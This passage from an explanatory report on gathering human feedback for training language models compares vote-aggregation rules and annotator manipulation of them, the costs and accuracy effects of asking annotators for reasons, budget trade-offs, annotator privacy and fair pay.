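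Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking approval from thousands of people could produce short, bland statements. They propose working in stages. For example, a thousand people could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, agree on a statement at each table, and combine the statements in groups of ten until one remains. Participants could check the result at each stage. However, a 20% minority spread evenly across the tables has only two members at each. If the table statements omit their view, it is missing from every later round, even though 200 people hold it. Carrying a dissenting statement forward from each table would reduce this risk.

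CoVal has a similar weakness, because language models helped decide which criteria were too vague, redundant or incompatible to keep. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions can reflect the models' quirks. They published CoVal-full alongside CoVal-core, so other researchers can see which criteria the pruning removed, but not those that the first round of cleaning had already discarded.

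### Annotators who answer strategically

The comparison of rules assumed that the annotators scored the answers honestly. Under the mean, the direct answer wins, although annotators 1, 2 and 3 each give it only a 4. Any one of them can make the compromise win by reporting 0 for the direct answer and 10 for the compromise. The direct answer's mean then falls to 5.6 and the compromise's rises to 6.4, so the annotator gets an answer they honestly score at 6.

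The max-min rule is even easier to exploit. If annotator 5 gives both the cautious answer and the compromise a 0, the direct answer has the highest minimum and wins. The median is harder to manipulate. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people whose honest ratings of a response are 3, 6 and 6. The first person can lower the mean from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how annotators can influence reward models by misreporting their preferences. They call a method strategyproof if no annotator can ever gain by doing this. They prove that two existing methods for diverse preferences, including one that uses a max-min rule, are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can make one of these methods almost useless by exaggerating a preference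 about a feature that nobody cares much about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with k annotators, any fully strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable welfare. The proof relies on a classic voting result that strategyproof rules must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

Their compromise is to estimate separately how much each annotator values each feature of a response, then take the median for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. This gives annotators almost nothing to gain by lying and approaches the best result as the numbers of annotators and judgments grow, but only under further assumptions about the features and the available policies. The data must also record which annotator gave each judgment, because otherwise a developer can't take a median across people.

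Wojtowicz and colleagues show that some simpler rules are strategyproof if people's preferences are weighted sums of known features. One is a separate majority vote on each pair of responses. Another is to follow the choice of a randomly selected annotator. Under either rule, an annotator can't gain by exaggerating, because only the direction of a preference counts. In the table, following a random annotator would produce the cautious answer 60% of the time and the direct one 40%, for an average score of 5.7 instead of 6.4. The loss can be far larger when a few people have very strong preferences, although it was limited in the four datasets the researchers examined.

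This creates a conflict for developers who want richer feedback, because ratings that can show how strongly a minority objects also let people exaggerate. A paid annotator who will never use the model has little reason to exaggerate, but participants in a public consultation have more, especially if they know their answers could change a company's rules. Under CoVal-full's scoring rule, one person could write three criteria that favour their view and rate each at +10, for a combined weight of 30. The criterion that 16 people rated at +6 would have a weight of only 12. A developer could limit this by capping the total weight of each person's criteria.

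## What the fuller record costs to collect and keep

Collecting five votes and five reasons for every preference pair costs more than collecting one label, because the developer pays for more annotators per item and more of each annotator's time. Someone then has to store the record, document it and keep it up to date. The record also puts annotators' privacy at risk, because detailed judgments can reveal who made them.

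### How long a reason takes

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) timed workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, highlighted the words that supported a label, or did both. Three workers handled each of the 200 sentences.

| Task | Time per sentence | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 141 seconds | $0.25 |
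| Highlights for a label already given | 110 seconds | $0.30 |
| Label and highlights | 263 seconds | $0.35 |

Adding highlights to a label took 87% more time but raised pay by only 40%, so workers earned less per hour when they also had to explain. Pay works out to about $6.40 an hour for labels and $4.80 for labels with highlights, although Joshi and colleagues report paying at least $16 an hour. The recorded times may be totals for all three workers, since more than two minutes is a long time to label one sentence. In that case, hourly pay was about $19 for labels and $14 for labels with highlights.

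Another experiment found that asking workers to support their answers with excerpts added almost no time. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016), Mechanical Turk workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. Some also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page to support their answer. Among people who had done at least 20 of these tasks, the average time was 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) analyses the same experiment further, so the two papers are one piece of evidence on timing.

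Two seconds is probably too low for most projects. The estimate leaves out newcomers, and both versions of the task paid $0.05, so workers who expected the excerpt to slow them down may have avoided that version or rushed it. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge this and also cite a 2007 study by Zaidan and colleagues in which highlighting several phrases in each film review doubled the annotation time.

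The results differ partly because the reasons required different amounts of work. Someone who has just searched a web page for relevant material can quickly copy a passage, whereas marking every important word is a second task. Explaining a preference between two responses probably falls in between. Annotators already have to read two long responses, but typing the 10 to 50 words of justification in HelpSteer3-Preference would take another 15 to 75 seconds at 40 words a minute, not counting time to think.

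Annotation costs far more when the documents are long and the readers are experts. For *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) hired four medical professionals to mark all the relevant evidence in reports of clinical trials. Each report took 31 minutes and, at $25 an hour, cost about $13. Other workers took five minutes to mark evidence in a film review, which cost about 71 cents at $8.50 an hour. The trial reports were about six times as long as the reviews and took six times as long to mark, at three times the hourly rate. At $100 an hour each, a panel of five specialists would cost about $260 per report.

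### Whether asking for a reason improves the label

Kutlu and colleagues compared workers' relevance judgments with official ones from trained assessors. Workers who had to supply an excerpt were more accurate, even though the researchers ignored the excerpts when they counted the votes.

| Judgment | Without excerpts | With excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 65% correct | 80% correct |
| Majority of five | 84% correct | 92% correct |

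One worker who had to paste an excerpt was nearly as accurate as five who didn't, at a fifth of the price. The requirement may have worked mainly by making people read the page. The researchers used no test questions and did not screen workers, so the task without the excerpt had little protection against careless clicking. The gain should be smaller for a developer with a trained and supervised workforce.

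Free-form reasons have a weaker record of improving accuracy. Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Drapeau and colleagues in which written justifications improved accuracy, but spending the same money on more annotators improved it further. In a 2017 study of image labels by Chang and colleagues, asking for justifications did not by itself raise accuracy.

Excerpts can also help after the vote. When Kutlu and colleagues dropped workers whose excerpts had little in common with anyone else's, the majority vote of the remaining workers was right 96% of the time. This is a good way to find careless workers when a question has a right answer, but on the back-pain pair it could remove annotator 5 for being the only one who mentioned cost.

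### What $10,000 buys

The *ER-TEST* prices give a rough idea of what a fixed budget can buy. The last column uses a price of about $0.47 for an explained label, instead of $0.35, so that workers earn the same per hour whether or not they explain.

| Annotators per item | Items with labels only | Items with highlights, at the prices paid | Items with highlights, at equal hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
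| 1 | 40,000 | 28,600 | 21,400 |
| 3 | 13,300 | 9,500 | 7,100 |
| 5 | 8,000 | 5,700 | 4,300 |

With a fixed budget, using five annotators per item instead of one divides the number of items by five, while asking for highlights divides it by 1.4 to 1.9. Adding four annotators therefore costs more than adding highlights. Written reasons would also cost more than highlights. The table leaves out platform fees, training and quality checks.

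For some purposes, how a developer divides the work matters as much as the total number of labels. For the same wages, a developer could get 40,000 labels from 40 people judging 1,000 items each or from 2,000 people judging 20 each. The smaller group gives a researcher enough data to learn each person's habits, while the larger one covers a wider range of people.

### More items or more annotators

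If errors are random and the aim is to teach a model a general pattern, n two-way labels, of which a share p is correct, are roughly as useful as n × (2p − 1)² perfect ones. Suppose each annotator is right 70% of the time, so a majority of five is right 84% of the time. With a budget for 40,000 judgments, single labels on 40,000 items are as useful as about 6,400 perfect labels, while majority labels on 8,000 items are as useful as about 3,600, so the money is better spent on single labels.

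This changes when the items are expensive. If an expert has to write each prompt for $2.50, the $10,000 buys about 3,600 items with one label each or 2,700 with five. The first set is worth about 580 perfect labels and the second about 1,200, so five annotators per item is the better choice. With these numbers, five becomes better than one once preparing an item costs more than about 29 cents. Prompts collected from users may cost less than that, and prompts written by physicians certainly cost more.

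The rule treats every dissenting vote as an error, so it can't guide a developer who wants to measure disagreement. Measuring disagreement takes many annotators on the same item. If 60% of the population prefers the cautious back-pain answer, a random panel of five will still favor the direct answer 32% of the time, and a panel of 25 will do so 15% of the time. If a researcher averages over many items, five votes on each are enough to show that a type of question tends to divide people, but they are too few to estimate reliably how the population splits on one pair.

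A developer could serve both aims by dividing the budget unevenly. At 25 cents a label, $8,000 would buy single labels on 32,000 training items, and the remaining $2,000 would buy 25 labels on each of 320 test items. The developer could then use the test set to check whether a model trained on single labels recognises disputed questions.

### Storage is cheap and upkeep is not

A million judgments, each with an identifier, a date and a 50-word reason, take up less than a gigabyte, which costs a few cents a month to store. Collecting the judgments at $0.35 each would cost $350,000. Saving money on storage is therefore not a good reason to delete the individual votes.

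The ongoing expense is the time people spend documenting how the data was collected. Later users need to know which instructions annotators saw, whether they could call a tie, and how the developer recruited them. If the instructions change halfway through, the record has to show which votes came before the change and which came after, because annotators were answering different questions. If this upkeep takes someone one eight-hour day a month at $50 an hour, it costs $4,800 a year, nearly half the original $10,000.

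Poor records also have drawbacks. In a pilot study by Kutlu and colleagues, workers agreed with one of the researchers but not with the official judgments used as the standard. The official record contained no reasons, and the researchers never found out why it differed. They switched to another collection for the main study, and suggest that stored rationales might have resolved the problem.

Annotators may also withdraw their consent. If annotator 3 asks the developer to delete their data, the vote on the back-pain pair changes from 3–2 to 2–2, and the label "A" no longer has a majority. The developer must then find every file and summary that used the vote and decide what to do about models already trained on it. It cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

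To honour such a request, the developer also needs a key that links annotator 3's identifier to a real person. Destroying the key protects annotators if the data leaks, but then the developer can't tell whose records to delete. Before they agree to take part, annotators should know whether the key will be kept or destroyed.

### How a record can identify its annotator

An anonymous identifier hides an annotator's name but links everything that person has said. Suppose a dataset with 6,400 annotators lists each person's country (20 options), age band (six), gender (two) and level of education (five). That allows 1,200 combinations, or about five people for each if they are spread evenly. Adding occupation, with 20 options, raises the number of combinations to 24,000, and about three quarters of the annotators would then be the only person with theirs. Real populations are uneven, so people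 with unusual backgrounds can be identified from fewer details.

Even without names in the dataset, a colleague who knows that someone does annotation work, and knows their age and job, could find their record if those details are unique and read thousands of their judgments about politics, religion or sex.

Written reasons add to the risk. Annotator 5 might explain their vote for the direct answer by writing that a visit cost $300 last month, just after they lost their job. Removing such details by hand is slow, and software will miss some. Even after the developer removes identifiers, writing style can link texts by the same person, as it did when the program learned to recognise VariErr's four annotators. Picking one author from thousands would be much harder, but an employer may only need to narrow the list to a few people.

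The risk of being identified is greatest for experts, since there are fewer of them. Phan would store each annotator's identity, credentials, years of experience, employer and specialty with every Rich Annotation Object, for later research rather than to give senior people more weight. A thirty-year specialist at a small hospital would be easy to recognise if the file became public.

In 2021, Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz recommended that dataset builders release annotator-level labels, with information about annotators' backgrounds where privacy allows. A developer could publish the labels with random identifiers and broad bands for age and occupation, and share the written reasons only with researchers who have signed an agreement. Giving each annotator a new identifier in every dataset limits what a stranger can learn by combining datasets, but it also prevents researchers from following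 one person's judgments across projects.

### What annotators are owed

Piece rates make it easy to underpay people for explaining themselves. For one of the *ERASER* tasks, DeYoung and colleagues paid $1.50 for marking evidence in an encyclopedia article, which took 21 minutes on average, or $4.29 an hour. They say the low pay was unintended and the task took longer than they expected. Developers can find this problem before the main study by timing people on the full task in a paid pilot. If they discover it later, they can pay the difference.

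People disagree about what hourly rate is fair. Kutlu and colleagues cite researchers who think requesters should pay at least the US minimum wage wherever a worker lives. They also warn that higher rates on open marketplaces could push work towards managed companies, one of which charged its clients $6.12 an hour at the time. This is a real concern for people who depend on open marketplaces, but it is a weak reason to pay less per hour for a harder task, because a developer who can't afford explanations for every item can ask for fewer.

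More demanding work needs other changes too. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend realistic deadlines, pay that doesn't put careful workers at a disadvantage, and an "unsure" option that people can use without penalty. Annotators who explain a judgment about self-harm have to think about the material for longer than those who only click a button, so they should be able to skip such items without losing pay.

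Phan argues that experts have little incentive to write carefully if they know that a majority vote will erase their reasoning. He expects boilerplate answers if they get nothing in return, so he proposes giving them reports on how their judgments develop over time. Nobody has tested whether such reports would improve the reasons experts write.

### Ways to spend less

A developer could collect votes first and ask for reasons only where people disagree. Chang and colleagues used a version of this for their image labels. Whether it saves money depends on how the developer pays. At the *ER-TEST* prices, five labels cost $1.25, and five sets of highlights collected later cost another $1.50. If 39% of items are disputed, as in MultiPref, the average is $1.84 per item. Asking all five people for both at once costs $1.75, because that study paid only ten cents extra for highlights made along with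 the label. Selective collection takes less working time, about 15 minutes per item instead of 22, so a developer who pays by the hour would spend about 30% less.

This approach doesn't record why annotators agreed, and people who choose the same label often have different reasons. Annotators who return to an item later must also reread it, and they may explain how they see it now rather than why they chose their original label.

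**Explanations may be needed for only a small share of items.** Joshi and colleagues trained a model to rely on the words people had highlighted, then tested it on three sets of reviews from other sources. Its average accuracy was 90.9% without highlights and 94.0% with highlights on all the training sentences. It reached 94.4% with highlights on only 5% of the sentences when the researchers chose ones in which an ordinary model gave no word much importance. With highlights on a random 5%, it reached 92.4%.

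The result is encouraging but noisy, since highlights on half the sentences, chosen the same way, gave only 92.3%. On artificial sentences that tested skills such as handling negation, the model improved only when it had all the highlights. Joshi and colleagues also replaced the individual highlights with a ready-made list of positive and negative words, and accuracy was again 94.0%, though no such list exists for what makes medical advice good. The model seems to have learned general positive and negative words from the highlights, and little that was particular to the annotators.

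Ghafouri and colleagues propose showing annotators about 5% of their items twice. In their example, five people each judge 2,000 items at $0.50 per judgment, so 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. If people give the same answer both times for 68% of repeated items, 500 repeats are enough to estimate that rate to within about four percentage points.

Repeats measure individuals far less well. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 per person, but even 20 leave a margin of about 20 points either way, which is too wide to justify dismissing anyone except someone who clicks almost at random. The proposal also assumes that each person judges many items. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference judged 20 to 30 pairs each on average, so repeating 5% of them would give only one or two repeats per person. With so few, repeats can show how stable the dataset is as a whole but not which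 annotators are unreliable.

More thorough checks cost more. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that adding reworded versions of some items creates 15% to 25% overhead. They assume that a skilled worker can write 1,000 such pairs in two to four hours, or 7 to 14 seconds each, which is hard to believe because rewording a prompt without changing its meaning is difficult. Retesting 20% to 30% of items after a week or two, comparing cultural groups and interviewing annotators would add at least half to the budget. Only the interviews and group comparisons can show that people understand a word like "helpful" differently.

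Annotators can choose reasons from a list of tags instead of writing prose. This takes a few seconds and lets the developer count the reasons, but it loses detail and any reason missing from the list. In a 2020 project on Arabic web search, Hasanain and colleagues let assessors write their own reason when nothing on the list fit. If assessors did this often, a developer would know that the list needed work.

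**A model can write the first draft.** Correcting a draft is quicker than writing a reason from scratch, but the draft can influence the annotator's vote as well as the wording of the reason, so annotators should vote before they see it. An unchanged draft is still ambiguous, because the annotator may have agreed with it or may not have read it. A developer can estimate how often people approve drafts unread by giving some annotators a draft that argues for the response they rejected. For pairs that no person explained, a model such as MetaRM can stand in for the missing critiques, within the limits described earlier.
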